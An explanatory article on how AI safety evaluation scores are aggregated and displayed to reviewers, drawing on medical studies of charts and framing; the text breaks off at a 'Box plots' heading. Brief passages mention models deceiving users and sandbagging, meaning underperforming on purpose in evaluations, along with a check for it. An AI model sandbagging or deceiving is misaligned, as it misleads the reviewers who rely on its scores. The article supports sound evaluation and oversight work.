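# Presenting AI evaluation scores to safety reviewers

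## What do evaluations produce, and what do reviewers decide from it?

An AI safety evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do, where the result bears on safety. Some evaluations measure dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into a computer network or helping someone make a chemical weapon. Others measure behaviour, such as how often a model deceives the person it works for or goes along with a user's delusions. Developers run these tests during training and before release, and publish some of the results in a model report, often called a system card or model card.

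A reviewer is anyone who must judge from the results whether a model is safe enough to train further or to release. Some reviewers are on the developer's safety team, while others work for an outside evaluator, an auditor or a regulator. They usually see a chart or a table that somebody has made from hundreds or thousands of individual scores.

### Items, runs and transcripts

The smallest unit of an evaluation is an item, which is one question, prompt or task. A run is one attempt by the model at one item, and a transcript is the full record of what the model wrote and did in that run. A language model normally picks its words with some randomness, so it can solve an item on one run and fail it on the next. Evaluators therefore often run each item several times. These terms vary between tools. In Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), an item is a "sample"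 and each repetition is an "epoch". Elsewhere, a run may be called a "trial" or a "rollout".

The number of scores grows quickly when each item is run many times. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026), a paper on evaluating models with small budgets, uses records with 80 runs of every item. At that rate, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems yields 2,400 scores per model, and a set of 3,600 questions from 72 academic fields yields 288,000. Safety evaluations whose runs take hours produce far fewer. In late 2026, UK AISI had OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra attempt a single task, breaking into a simulated company network, 12 times, according to UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*, a Ukrainian news report that relays The Guardian.

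### Four kinds of score

UK AISI's *Scoring*, part of the Inspect documentation, describes scoring as the step that turns a model's raw output into a score for each item. Four kinds of score are common in safety work.

The simplest score is pass or fail, which evaluators usually store as 1 or 0. Software can often assign it automatically. UK AISI lists ways to do this, such as extracting a specific answer from the output or checking whether the model produced a valid file.

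Open-ended conversations have no answer key, so evaluators give the transcript to a judge model, an AI model that scores another model's responses. In Petri, an open-source auditing tool that began at Anthropic, an auditor model invents a user and a situation and talks with the model under test, by default for up to 30 turns. The judge model then rates the transcript from 1 to 10 on up to 38 built-in dimensions and justifies each rating in writing, citing particular messages. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* describes one dimension, "concerning", as the model doing something concretely concerning or dangerous. High ratings are bad on most dimensions but good on a few, such as "admirable". A higher rating means more of the quality being rated, but nobody has established that the step from 2 to 3 is as large as the step from 8 to 9, and averaging the ratings assumes that it is.

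A continuous measure can take any value on a scale, such as hours, dollars or the share of a text that matches a reference. In the network test, GPT-6.2 Astra reached its goal, the administrator's encrypted password, in all 12 runs. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computation, while the average run took 15 hours and cost about $168. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had also succeeded every time but much more slowly. Because the two models have the same pass rate, a reviewer needs the run times to see the difference between them.

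Finally, an evaluator may divide a long task into stages and count how many the model completes. Under a pass-or-fail rule, a model that stalls at the first stage of a ten-stage network attack gets the same failing result as one that stalls at the last, although a reviewer would want to treat them very differently.

### From a grid of scores to one number

Runs and items form a grid. In the invented example below, each item is a simulated intrusion, and a 1 means the model got in.

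| Item | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Mean for the item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

Aggregation reduces many scores to one or a few. UK AISI's *Best Practices for Evaluations* explains that Inspect does this in two stages, first across the runs of each item and then across the items. By default, the first stage takes the mean of each item's scores, which gives the last column. The mean of that column, 0.40, summarizes all twenty entries, and a model report would print it as a success rate of 40%.

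Other rules give different numbers for the same grid. UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics* includes a rule that counts only the best run of each item, which gives 75% because the model got into three of the four networks at least once. Another rule estimates the probability that every run succeeds, which gives 25% because only item 1 succeeded in all five runs. The 75% figure is closer to the situation of an attacker who can retry as often as he likes. Evaluators may also report the median, which is the middle score when the scores are sorted, or halfway between the two middle scores if their number is even. The median of the four item means is 0.3.

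When Inspect shows a single headline figure for an evaluation, it uses the first metric of the first score unless the evaluator has chosen another. The headline figure can therefore be an accident of set-up, and UK AISI warns that the default can pick the wrong one, for example when a quick sanity check happens to run first.

A single number leaves out the distribution, which is how often each score occurs across items and runs. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives a real example in *New Report*, its February 2026 summary of a publication on the statistics of AI benchmarks. A set of language models averaged roughly 83% on each of two reasoning tasks, one of word problems about small tables and one about whether logical arguments are valid. On the table task, the models were fairly consistent on any given question, and results varied more between questions. On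 the logic task, their results on the same question varied more from run to run. This difference matters to a reviewer who cares about reliability, but the averages don't show it.

Readers seldom see the grid itself. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), a position paper, criticises evaluators for routinely discarding the item-level results that every benchmark run generates once they have the aggregate. To show that keeping these results is practical, the researchers assembled an archive of more than 10.7 million responses to over 160,000 items from 444 models. Much of their argument concerns faulty items and leaked test questions, which an average can't reveal, but it applies at least as strongly to rare dangerous behaviour.

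### Who reviews, and when

Developers now conduct internal reviews at several points in a model's life. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to internal use, and again before it is released to outside customers. An internal Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published two months earlier, argued that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). A reviewer may therefore have to make a decision about a partly trained model, using whatever evaluations are available at the time.

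McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) write in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, that in-house teams and external evaluators often conduct and review these evaluations under intense time pressure. They add that governments and other third parties need the evidence to avoid both too much caution and too little, and may have only the model report to rely on. Unlike an internal reviewer, a regulator who doubts a published average usually cannot open a transcript to check it.

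### Four questions

Reviewers in these different seats bring much the same questions, and each question depends on a different part of the distribution.

Reviewers often decide first whether the model is past a threshold, meaning a score or rate, fixed in advance, at which their decision changes. They can tell this from the share of results at or beyond the threshold. Bloom, an Anthropic tool that generates many test scenarios for one behaviour, reports such a share directly. A judge model rates every run from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appeared. The paper released with the tool, *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), uses the proportion of runs that scored 7 or more as the main figure in its benchmarks.

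Developers' policies complicate this because they mostly state their thresholds in prose. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that a model reaches the company's Critical level for cybersecurity if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. No single test score is equivalent to that description. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 shows how one developer gets from scores to a decision. Anthropic treats the model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons but not with novel ones, based on a portfolio of evaluations. The results differed only modestly from those of an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, and several weaknesses that had counted as disqualifying in that model had not improved. Because this judgement rests on the pattern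 of scores, a reviewer needs to see them together to check it.

A reviewer may also want to know whether the new model is worse than the last one. This requires comparing the two models' score distributions on the same items under the same conditions. The change can differ by topic. In long conversations, Opus 5.5 did better than Opus 5 on biological weapons but worse on surveillance and influence operations, so an average over all topics could have barely changed. It scored slightly lower on election integrity, but the difference was within the margin of error, so chance could account for it.

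The proviso about conditions matters because a score can depend on which model plays the user in the test (the auditor). Gupta and colleagues changed only the auditor. For one planted quirk, the gap between the altered model and the ordinary one was about 6 points with most auditors, but 1 point with GPT-5. If a developer switched auditors between two releases, the resulting difference in scores could be mistaken for a change in the model.

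To judge how bad a model's worst behaviour is, a reviewer needs the highest scores, how many there are, and the transcripts behind them. Anthropic built Petri partly for this purpose, and its judge's ratings help direct human readers to the most concerning transcripts. These rare, extreme scores are the tail of the distribution, the part that a small evaluation is most likely to miss. If a model does something dangerous in one run out of a hundred, and the runs are independent, then 12 runs have an 11% chance of catching it at least once, and 200 runs have an 87% chance. A reviewer can therefore conclude little from the worst observed score unless the number of runs is reported with it.

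Finally, reviewers have to decide whether to trust the result. That depends partly on how much scores vary when evaluators repeat the same item, and when the judge model rates the same transcript again. Gupta and colleagues tested both. Scenarios with high or low average ratings gave stable results on repetition, while those in the middle could score high or low. Claude models almost never changed their rating of a transcript across five attempts, whereas GPT-5's ratings varied a good deal. The researchers also labelled 40 transcripts by hand, and the ratings of their chosen judge, Claude Opus 4.1, had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human ones (1 would mean that judge and humans ranked the transcripts in the same order). That is good agreement, but the sample was small, and the researchers had refined the judge's instructions partly by studying that model's mistakes.

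A low score is weak reassurance until someone has checked why it is low, and the score itself doesn't show the reason. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* counts both a wrong answer and a refusal as 0 by default, and averaging over runs removes the label that distinguished them. The difference matters greatly in a test of dangerous knowledge, because a model that refuses may know the answer. A model may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, describes a check Anthropic ran on an earlier model, in which a model graded a random sample of 1,000 evaluation transcripts for sandbagging or refusals. He objects that the check works only if the model at least occasionally reveals sandbagging in its visible reasoning, and he doubts that this will last.

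### Two models with the same mean

Suppose a judge model rates 200 responses from each of two models by how concerning they are, on a scale from 1 (nothing of concern) to 10.

| Rating | Responses from Model A | Responses from Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 175 |
| 3 | 100 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 25 |
| Total | 200 | 200 |

Model A's ratings add up to 100 × 1 + 100 × 3 = 400, and Model B's to 175 × 1 + 25 × 9 = 400. Both means are 2.0.

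## Does the form of a display change decisions?

A report that gave only the means would make Models A and B look equal, and a reviewer would need the ratings to see that Model B produced 25 responses with a score of 9. Those two displays contain different information, so it is unsurprising if they lead to different verdicts. But experts sometimes decide differently even when two displays contain the same information, which is more troubling. Most of the evidence for this comes from medicine.

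### One data set in four displays

In the experiment closest to a safety review, *Influence of data display formats on physician investigators' decisions* (Elting, Martin and colleagues, 1999), 34 doctors who ran cancer trials at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas each played the lead investigator of an imaginary trial comparing a conventional treatment with a new one. Each doctor saw interim results and chose whether to stop for an unplanned statistical analysis or enrol more patients and collect more data. Investigators make informal checks like this by eye, without statistical tests, between the formal ones.

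Every doctor made the choice four times, from a table, a pie chart, a stacked bar graph and an icon display, in which each block stands for one patient. All four displays used the same numbers and differed only in which treatment was better, but the researchers told the doctors that the four trials were unrelated. The better treatment worked for 88% of patients and the other for 62%, in groups of 50 and 60. If the treatments were equally good, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about twice in a thousand trials (P = 0.002). The researchers therefore counted stopping as the correct decision every time, although the displays didn't include the P value.

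| Display | Correct decisions | Doctors who preferred it |
|---|---|---|
| Icon display | 82% | 0 |
| Table (both versions) | 68% | 21 |
| Pie chart | 56% | 5 |
| Stacked bar graph | 56% | 8 |

The abstract of Elting and colleagues' paper gives 43% for bar graphs, while the results section gives 56%. The 56% figure is almost certainly right, because no whole number of doctors out of 34 comes to 43%, and only 56% fits the paper's accuracy figures for senior doctors (71%) and junior doctors (60%) over all four displays.

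None of the doctors said that the four data sets looked alike, and six said, without being asked, that the data differed too much for a comparison of the displays to be meaningful. Decisions took about 35 seconds with every display, so the icon display's advantage didn't come from doctors looking at it for longer.

The doctors' preferences were a poor guide to what helped them. Nobody chose the icon display as a favourite, and eight of the 34 expressed considerable contempt for it. The experiment included the bar graph and the pie chart because investigators at the hospital asked for them more often than any other graph, and both did badly. A developer who asks its reviewers which chart they want could easily end up with a worse one.

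Of the doctors who saw a table of failure rates, 93% made the correct decision, compared with 47% of those who saw a table of response rates (P = 0.004). This was the largest gap in the study. The groups were small (the percentages imply 14 of 15 doctors and 9 of 19), but no other result on correct decisions in the paper has stronger statistical support.

This also makes the result for icons harder to interpret. All three graphs showed failures as well as responses, whereas each table showed only one of them. The 68% for tables therefore averages two very different displays, one that beat the icons and one that did worse than any graph. Showing failures can't fully explain the icons' result, because the pie charts and bar graphs showed them too. Elting and colleagues suggest that seeing every failure as a separate block may make the difference between treatments easier to judge than comparing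 two rates.

### How much weight the experiment can bear

Walker (1999), in the journal letter *Influence of data display formats on decisions to stop clinical trials*, called the abstract of Elting and colleagues' study deceptive. The abstract lists the accuracy of all four displays and then gives P = 0.03, which a reader could take to mean that icons led to more accurate decisions than tables. The direct comparison of icons and tables gave P = 0.17, so chance could easily account for the difference. Elting and colleagues replied that the 0.03 came from their planned test across all four displays, and that the pairwise tests had too few observations to be conclusive.

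Walker's argument is stronger. A test across four displays can show that they differ somewhere, but not that icons are better than tables. Even the icon display's advantage over pie charts and bar graphs (P = 0.03 each) would not be statistically significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons.

A more serious limit for anyone designing a safety review is that stopping the trial was always the correct answer, so a display that alarmed every doctor into stopping would have scored 100%. To find out whether icons improve judgement or merely make people more cautious, the researchers would have needed to show doctors a second data set, with no real difference between the treatments, and count how many stopped that trial too. They acknowledge that icons might lead people to overreact to differences with no clinical importance, and such false alarms matter in AI reviews as well.

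Some of the "errors" may also have been reasonable. A careful investigator might refuse on principle to interrupt a trial after a single look at the data, and Elting and colleagues concede that some would not call this an error. The experiment took place at one hospital, with hypothetical patients, and the researchers ask readers to treat it with caution until other centres have confirmed it.

### Icons, bars and tables in other trials

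Later research doesn't confirm that icons are best. *Effect of different visual presentations on the comprehension of prognostic information* (Abukmail, Bakhit and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 11 randomized trials with 9,737 participants. The trials tested how well patients and members of the public understood the likely course of a disease, mostly cancer. The reviewers concluded that no display was consistently better than the others.

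Three of those trials compared icon displays (also called pictographs or icon arrays) with bar graphs, and the review reports no statistically significant difference in any of them. But participants gave a higher share of correct answers with icons in all three (89% against 87%, 51% against 42%, and 91% against 64%). The last gap comes from a single question in a trial with 682 participants and is hard to explain by chance, so "no difference" seems too strong a summary of that trial.

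Comparisons of icons with tables had mixed results. In a study of information about prostate cancer screening, 72% of answers were correct with icons and 61% with a table. A companion study on breast cancer screening found a smaller advantage for icons, 62% to 58%. Two other studies added icons to a table and compared this with the table alone. Understanding was better with the added icons in the face-to-face version (80% against 74%) but worse online (60% against 75%), and the original researchers judged the formats about equally good.

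Unlike Elting's, these trials mainly measured whether people could extract the right number. People can make good or poor decisions whether or not they read the number correctly. Four of the 11 trials also asked what people intended to do, and the display had inconsistent effects on their answers. The review excluded health professionals, so it provides little evidence about how experts read the same charts.

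Thompson, Wines and colleagues (2023), in *Healthcare providers' understanding of data displays of clinical trial information*, found only 15 articles on the subject from three decades, 13 of which included physicians. Where researchers had tested comprehension, scores were average or fell short of mastery. Only four articles examined prescribing decisions, all of them hypothetical, and Thompson and colleagues say it is unknown whether misreading a chart affects what doctors do in practice.

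The two reviews' findings on preferences are mostly consistent with Elting's experiment. Thompson and colleagues found that less popular formats, such as icon displays, often led to better comprehension. In one trial in Abukmail and colleagues' review, 420 men judged formats for showing the risk that prostate cancer would return. They liked bar graphs most and icons least, but their preferences were not significantly related to their understanding. Another trial found higher satisfaction with icons than with a crowded bar graph, so dislike of icons isn't universal. The safer conclusion is that preference and performance have to be measured separately.

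Abukmail and colleagues also found some support for showing less at once. In one trial, people understood icon displays of two treatment options better than displays of four. In another, people did better when shown survival alone than when shown survival and two causes of death together. Safety reviewers often need to see several outcomes side by side, but these trials suggest splitting them over several simple charts.

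### Failure rates and success rates

Elting's other finding, about success and failure wording, is part of a larger literature on framing, the effect of describing the same fact in different terms. *The effects of information framing on the practices of physicians* (McGettigan, Sly and colleagues, 1999) reviewed 12 articles on randomized trials with doctors. In simple cases, doctors viewed a treatment most favorably when its results were presented as a relative reduction in risk or in terms of gains. Clinical experience, cost and the risk of causing harm could all reduce this effect, and other influences on the decision could cancel it. The trials had many methodological shortcomings, and none examined actual clinical practice.

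*Doctors and Patients' Susceptibility to Framing Bias* reports a later and much larger experiment, a postal survey answered by 1,431 doctors and 1,121 recently hospitalized patients. They all read about a new drug that worked better than an old one but had more side effects. One group read that 96% of patients survived on the new drug and 94% on the old. Another read that 4% died on the new drug and 6% on the old, and another that the new drug cut deaths by one-third. The last group read all three descriptions and served as the standard for judging the others.

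I.M. Matters' *Risk framing alters perception of benefit; doctors just as prone as patients* (2011) reports that people shown death rates judged a drug about the same as people given the full information. The odds of a more favourable rating were 0.45 times those of the fully informed group when people saw survival rates, and 4.4 times when they saw the relative reduction. If half of the fully informed group had rated the drug as effective, these odds ratios would correspond to about 31% of the survival group and 81% of the relative-reduction group. Doctors were as susceptible to the framing as patients, which the researchers hadn't expected.

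Simple arithmetic may explain why survival rates make a drug look weaker than death rates do. A rise in survival from 94% to 96% looks tiny, but the same change cuts deaths by a third, from 6% to 4%. Similarly, in Elting's data, the better treatment's response rate was 1.4 times the worse one's (88% against 62%), but the worse treatment's failure rate was more than three times the better one's (38% against 12%). Elting and colleagues offer another explanation, which is that people weigh losses more heavily than equal gains (loss aversion). Their experiment can't show which explanation is right.

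The form of a display is especially likely to affect how reviewers read AI safety results because most of the rates are close to 0% or 100%. Suppose a new model responds safely to 99.4% of dangerous requests and the old one to 99.8%. A reviewer may conclude that little has changed, although the new model gives 6 unsafe responses per thousand dangerous requests and the old one gave 2. Reporting only that unsafe responses have tripled would make the change seem too large, because it leaves out how rare they are. The postal survey's results support giving the absolute failure rates for both models.

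The evidence is mixed. In McGettigan and colleagues' review, doctors viewed results more favorably when they were framed as gains, but in the later survey, survival rates made the drug less attractive. This may be partly because of the question the doctors were asked, since a high survival rate makes a treatment look good when it is described on its own but makes the difference between two treatments harder to see.

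Two trials in Abukmail and colleagues' review compared survival curves with mortality curves. One found no difference in understanding. In the other, people shown survival curves did 13 percentage points better and were also more likely to choose preventive surgery over annual examinations. *Framing the numerical findings of Cochrane plain language summaries* gave 91 students summaries of medical research in positive or negative terms and found no difference in how effective they thought the treatments were, but the trial was too small to rule out a modest effect. Failure rates are a sensible default for spotting a difference between two models, but they don't improve understanding in every setting.

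The words around a chart can also affect how readers interpret it. In *Physician Interpretation of Data of Uncertain Clinical Utility*, Boudewyns, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021) showed 1,531 physicians promotional leaflets for fictional cancer drugs. Each leaflet contained a chart of weak or preliminary evidence, and some versions added a note about its limits. In the experiment with bar charts, physicians who saw a note answered 3.4 of 5 questions correctly on average, compared with 2.7 for those who did not. In the experiment with survival curves, notes raised the share who recognized that the data did not clearly translate into clinical benefit from 31% to 44%, so more than half of the physicians who saw a note still missed this. In none of the three experiments did the notes significantly change how beneficial physicians thought the drug would be. Similarly, a caveat under a chart in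 a model report can probably correct some readers' understanding of the evidence without changing their overall impression.

### Tables against graphs

The medical displays each showed only a few numbers. A model report may compare several models on dozens of tests, so it is more like the tables statisticians publish when they compare methods on simulated data. In *The Communicability of Graphical Alternatives to Tabular Displays of Statistical Simulation Studies*, Cook and Teo (2011) tested whether readers do better with graphs than with such tables.

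The researchers took six published tables and drew a graph of each. Their 20 participants were ten undergraduates near the end of a statistics degree and ten doctoral students or faculty members. Each participant answered five questions using one table and five using a graph of a different study, in random order. A typical question was which test usually had the lowest power, meaning the lowest chance of detecting a real effect. Answering it required comparing many numbers across several conditions, much as a reviewer does when judging which model is worst across a set of evaluations.

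Readers answered each question an average of 27 seconds faster with graphs. With tables, the undergraduates took almost twice as long and the experienced readers about 50% longer. Undergraduates answered 82% of questions correctly from graphs but only 60% from tables, although the uncertainty range for that gap was wide, from 2 to 42 percentage points. The experienced readers did about equally well with both, at 78% and 80%.

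Cook and Teo designed the graphs carefully, with attention to spacing, labels and colour, but used the tables as originally published. Their survey of three statistics journals suggests that such tables are often hard to read. Over a third contained more than 100 numbers, 86% printed three or more digits, and 38% required readers to compare figures across a row instead of down a column. The experiment therefore compared good graphs with ordinary tables. Tables with rounded figures in a helpful order might have narrowed the gap.

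In Elting's experiment, by contrast, the table did at least as well as the pie chart and the bar graph, but the two studies set different tasks with very different amounts of data. Elting's doctors compared two treatments in two groups of patients, and a small table works well for that, especially if it reports failures. Cook and Teo's readers had to find a pattern among many numbers, and a graph let them do so without holding the figures in memory. The type of graph also matters. A stacked bar graph requires people to judge lengths without a common baseline, and a pie chart requires them to judge angles. Earlier research on perception found that people judge both less accurately than positions along a shared scale.

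### Experiments with AI results

Nobody appears to have repeated Elting's experiment with AI safety reviewers, which would mean showing them the same evaluation results in different displays and recording whether they would release the model. Such a study may exist, perhaps unpublished inside a developer, but the closest published work addresses a different question.

*ExCritique* (Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque, 2026) studied how people check automated scores. Software scored a large set of explanations that AI models had written for their answers to questions about images. Each explanation received a score from 0 to 1 on each of three measures, such as whether the image supports its claims. The researchers built an interactive tool that shows the distribution of scores on each measure. Users can select part of a distribution to see the examples in it and the evidence for their scores.

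They designed it after interviewing nine AI researchers and practitioners. One said, "The first thing I would want to see is the distribution of results," and then wanted examples from it. Another admitted that in practice their team looked at a sample of responses, and that this wasn't very satisfactory.

Sixteen AI researchers and practitioners then used both the tool and a simpler, spreadsheet-like display to look for faulty explanations and doubtful scores. With the tool, they found more examples with potential problems and reported understanding the scores better, but some preferred the simpler display for concentrating on individual cases.

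This result gives some support to showing reviewers more than an average, but it doesn't isolate the effect of a chart. The tool combined distributions with filters, a map of similar examples and detailed evidence, and any of these could have produced the gain. Some of the additional potential problems that participants found may also have been false alarms. The participants were looking for faults and didn't have to decide whether a model was safe enough to use.

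Shen, Jin and colleagues studied how lay readers understand confusion matrices in *Designing Alternative Representations of Confusion Matrices to Support Non-Expert Public Understanding*. A confusion matrix is a table that counts a classifier's correct and incorrect decisions of each kind, for example how many people it wrongly predicted would commit another crime. The researchers interviewed 7 people and surveyed 102 about what made these tables difficult, then designed four alternatives. A later work, *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and its Applications* (2022), combined the two that had performed best, a flow chart and a bar chart. It reported that adding the totals in each category was very helpful when people had to compare two matrices. Safety reviewers have more training than lay readers, but the successful designs again showed counts of cases along with their context.

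Reviewers have to rely on medical studies for evidence about the decision itself, and some findings apply to AI better than others. Trial investigators and AI reviewers face a similar choice between continuing and stopping for a closer look, and both often compare two rates. In Elting's study, senior doctors were not significantly less affected by a poor display, and in the postal survey, doctors were swayed as easily as patients. Expertise in AI may well not protect reviewers either. The framing result probably applies best, since rates of 99.8% and 99.4% look alike whether they describe patients or model responses.

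Of the findings from the medical trials, the ranking of chart types applies least well to AI evaluations. Elting's icon display needed 110 blocks, but an evaluation with thousands of runs would fill the page with them. A dangerous behaviour may occur once in a thousand runs, whereas her worse treatment failed 38% of the time. A judge model's ratings run from 1 to 10 rather than recording only whether a patient responded. Reviewers can also argue with colleagues and sometimes open a transcript, which was not possible in a 35-second decision. These differences could weaken the effect of a display, or strengthen it if a hurried committee relies on one prominent chart. The medical trials also do not establish how readers respond to error bars or to an axis that runs in an unexpected direction.

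### AI models as readers of charts

Reviewers increasingly have AI models read and summarize evaluation results for them. In *Does visualization help AI understand data?*, Li, Sun and Wattenberg (2025) tested whether charts help models interpret data. They asked GPT 4.1 and Claude 3.5, which accept images as well as text, to describe patterns in artificial data. Some data sets contained two to five clusters of points, some followed a curve that rises and then falls, and some contained one outlier, a point far from the rest.

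Two models, GPT 4.1 and Claude 3.5, each received 1,200 data sets in five forms, for a total of 12,000 trials: the numbers alone, the numbers with a blank image, the numbers with a wrong chart, the numbers with the correct chart, and the correct chart alone. A correct chart helped in all three tasks, and generally helped more as the pattern became subtler. When the data had four or five clusters, GPT 4.1 was at least 2.3 times as accurate with the correct chart as without it, and Claude 3.5 was at least 1.7 times as accurate. The blank image brought no such gain, so the improvement came from the chart's content.

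When the models had only the numbers, they tended to calculate means, ranges and similar statistics, while with only the chart they wrote shorter answers about its visible features. An AI assistant that summarizes Models A and B from a list of ratings could therefore report that both average 2.0 and miss the 25 high ratings. Finding an outlier is the task most like looking for a rare dangerous response, and the models generally did it as well or better with the numbers and the chart together than with the chart alone.

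On some of the curved data sets, however, Claude 3.5 did 3.7 times as well with the chart alone as with the chart and the numbers. On the subtlest ones, it misread even a correct chart, usually describing the curve as leveling off.

The models performed worst when they were given a wrong chart. They did worse than with no chart, even though they also had the true numbers. In the cluster task, they mentioned the mismatch between the chart and the data in only 7 of 800 trials. A human reader who skims may make the same mistake, but the experiment had no human participants, so it can't show whether people or models are more easily fooled.

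Li and colleagues call their results a proof of concept. They used simple, artificial data and did not test models that could run their own analysis code or models that reason at length before answering. Much more capable models have since replaced the two they tested. The finding that charts can help is more likely to hold for newer models than any particular accuracy figure is.

A display that works well for people may work poorly for a model. *Toward a Machine Bertin* (Keith-Norambuena, 2026) points out that almost every rule of chart design is based on experiments with human viewers. In the studies it reviews, models made different kinds of errors from people. GPT-4 could describe trends but struggled to read single values, which people find easy. Small chart changes that didn't reduce people's accuracy lowered the scores of some openly available models by up to 34.5%. Researchers also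 repeated classic experiments that rank position, length and angle by how accurately viewers judge them, and the ranking for image-reading models differed from the one for people.

Most of that evidence concerns models from 2024 or earlier, and newer models may no longer have some of the weaknesses it found. The usual remedy is to convert the chart into a table or structured text before the model reads it. Keith-Norambuena agrees that this is useful but argues that researchers should also look for charts that suit machines, though he doesn't claim to know what those would look like.

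For a safety review, it seems wise to publish the underlying scores along with the chart, so that a person can look at the chart and a model can calculate from the scores. Li and colleagues' wrong-chart trials also suggest having the model analyse the scores before it sees the developer's chart.

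## How can thousands of per-example scores be shown?

A model can calculate from a file of raw scores, but a person judging thousands of results needs a chart. Several kinds of chart show individual scores, or counts of them, without averaging first. Each is useful for different questions and stops working at a different number of points.

### Strip plots and dot plots

A strip plot shows each run as a dot along a single score axis. With one strip per model, a reviewer can see every result, including a lone extreme one, and can tell whether the evaluation had 12 runs or 200.

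Weissgerber, Milic and colleagues (2015), in *Beyond Bar and Line Graphs*, recommend strip plots for small samples. Of the 703 articles they reviewed from leading physiology journals, about 86% contained a bar graph of continuous data, usually showing means and standard errors, while only 13% contained a strip plot. In three-quarters of the articles reviewed, the smallest group in any figure had two to six observations, which is too few to summarize with a mean.

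The researchers drew four data sets that produce nearly the same bar graph, to show what such a graph can conceal. Each data set compares two groups. In the first, the groups differ slightly and overlap a lot. In the second, a single outlier accounts for the apparent difference. The third may contain two separate clusters, and in the fourth, one group has only three observations. A reader who saw strip plots instead would draw a different conclusion from each data set.

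Some safety evaluations are just as small. UK AISI's 12 runs of the simulated network attack would fit on one strip, and a reviewer could see whether the run that took 5 hours 18 minutes was a fluke or one of several fast ones, which the average of 15 hours doesn't show.

When two models attempt the same items, a plot can show each item's two scores as dots joined by a line. Weissgerber and colleagues give three examples of paired data with almost identical means. In the first, every value rises; in the second, the changes have no consistent direction; and in the third, some subjects seem to respond and others don't. If the subjects were test items, the third pattern could mean that a new model had become much worse on a few topics and stayed the same on the rest.

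A dot plot stacks dots that share a score, so the height of each stack shows the count. It works for up to one or two hundred results. In the earlier example of two models with the same mean, 175 of Model B's 200 responses had a rating of 1. At 5 pixels per dot, that stack would be 875 pixels high, which is most of the height of an ordinary monitor.

### When dots cover one another

In a plain strip plot, Model B's 200 responses would appear as two dots, one at 1 and one at 9. The dot at 9 would look the same whether it represented one response or 25. This problem, called overplotting, affects any crowded chart, but it occurs with whole-number ratings even in small evaluations.

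Judge ratings pile up on a few values partly because a 1-to-10 scale has only ten points, so 2,000 runs average 200 per point. A well-behaved model also earns the lowest rating most of the time. Rating each transcript again adds little spread if the judge is consistent, and Gupta and colleagues found that Claude models are. Averaging five runs of each item spreads the dots out, because the average moves in steps of 0.2, but it also turns a single 10 among four 1s into an unremarkable 2.8.

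One remedy is jitter, which moves each dot a small random distance so that dots with the same score no longer coincide. The dots should move across the strip, not along the score axis, or the chart will show the wrong scores. Weissgerber and colleagues offer a free spreadsheet template that does this. Jitter works well for a few hundred dots, but several thousand with the same score merge into a solid band again.

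If the dots are partly transparent, crowded areas look darker, but only until they are nearly black. With dots that are 10% opaque, 22 overlapping dots look about 90% black and 44 look 99% black, so a reader can't distinguish 44 dots from 4,400.

For larger sets, it is better to count the results at each score and show each count by the length of a bar, the size of a marker or the darkness of a colour. With whole-number ratings, this preserves the full distribution. However, a reviewer can no longer pick out an individual run unless the chart is interactive and clicking on a bar lists its runs.

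### Histograms and cumulative plots

A histogram divides the scale into intervals, called bins, and draws a bar for the number of results in each. It shows where most scores lie and whether they form one group or several. It can show any number of results but is useful only when there are a fair number. With 12 runs, most bars would be zero, one or two results high, and a dot plot would show the results more directly.

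The width of a histogram's bins can create peaks and dips that aren't in the data. Suppose a judge's whole-number ratings are spread evenly from 1 to 10, and the plotting software divides that range into six bins of width 1.5. The first bin contains ratings 1 and 2, the second only 3, the third 4 and 5, and the fourth only 6. Drawing one bar per whole number avoids this problem.

For continuous measures such as run time, no choice of bins is as obvious. *Analyzing the fine structure of distributions*, a comparison of plotting methods, left most settings at their defaults because non-experts would do the same. Histograms were worse at revealing two groups in the data because the default bins were too wide. Violin plots, which smooth the scores into a curve, also depended strongly on their settings.

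Rare results can become invisible, which is a more serious problem for safety reviewers. If 9,000 of 10,000 runs have a rating of 1 and their bar is 450 pixels high, a bar for 10 runs with a rating of 10 would be half a pixel high. Printing the count above each bar solves this, as does adding a second panel that shows only the ratings above the threshold, on its own scale.

A cumulative plot needs no bins. The software sorts the scores and draws a line that steps up at each one, so the line's height at any score is the percentage of responses with that score or lower. To find the percentage at or above a threshold of 7, a reviewer subtracts the height just below 7 from 100%. Model A's line reaches 50% at a score of 1 and 100% at 3, so none of its responses score 7 or higher. Model B's line jumps to 87.5% at 1 and stays flat until 9, so 12.5% of its responses do.

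Cumulative lines avoid overplotting, and several models fit on one chart because each needs only a line. They suit questions about a threshold when the evaluation has hundreds or thousands of runs. However, they are less familiar than histograms, and a cluster of scores appears as a steep stretch of line, which is easier to overlook than a peak. Rare results are also hard to see, because a tail of one run in a thousand takes up half a pixel at the top of a 500-pixel chart.

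### Box plots

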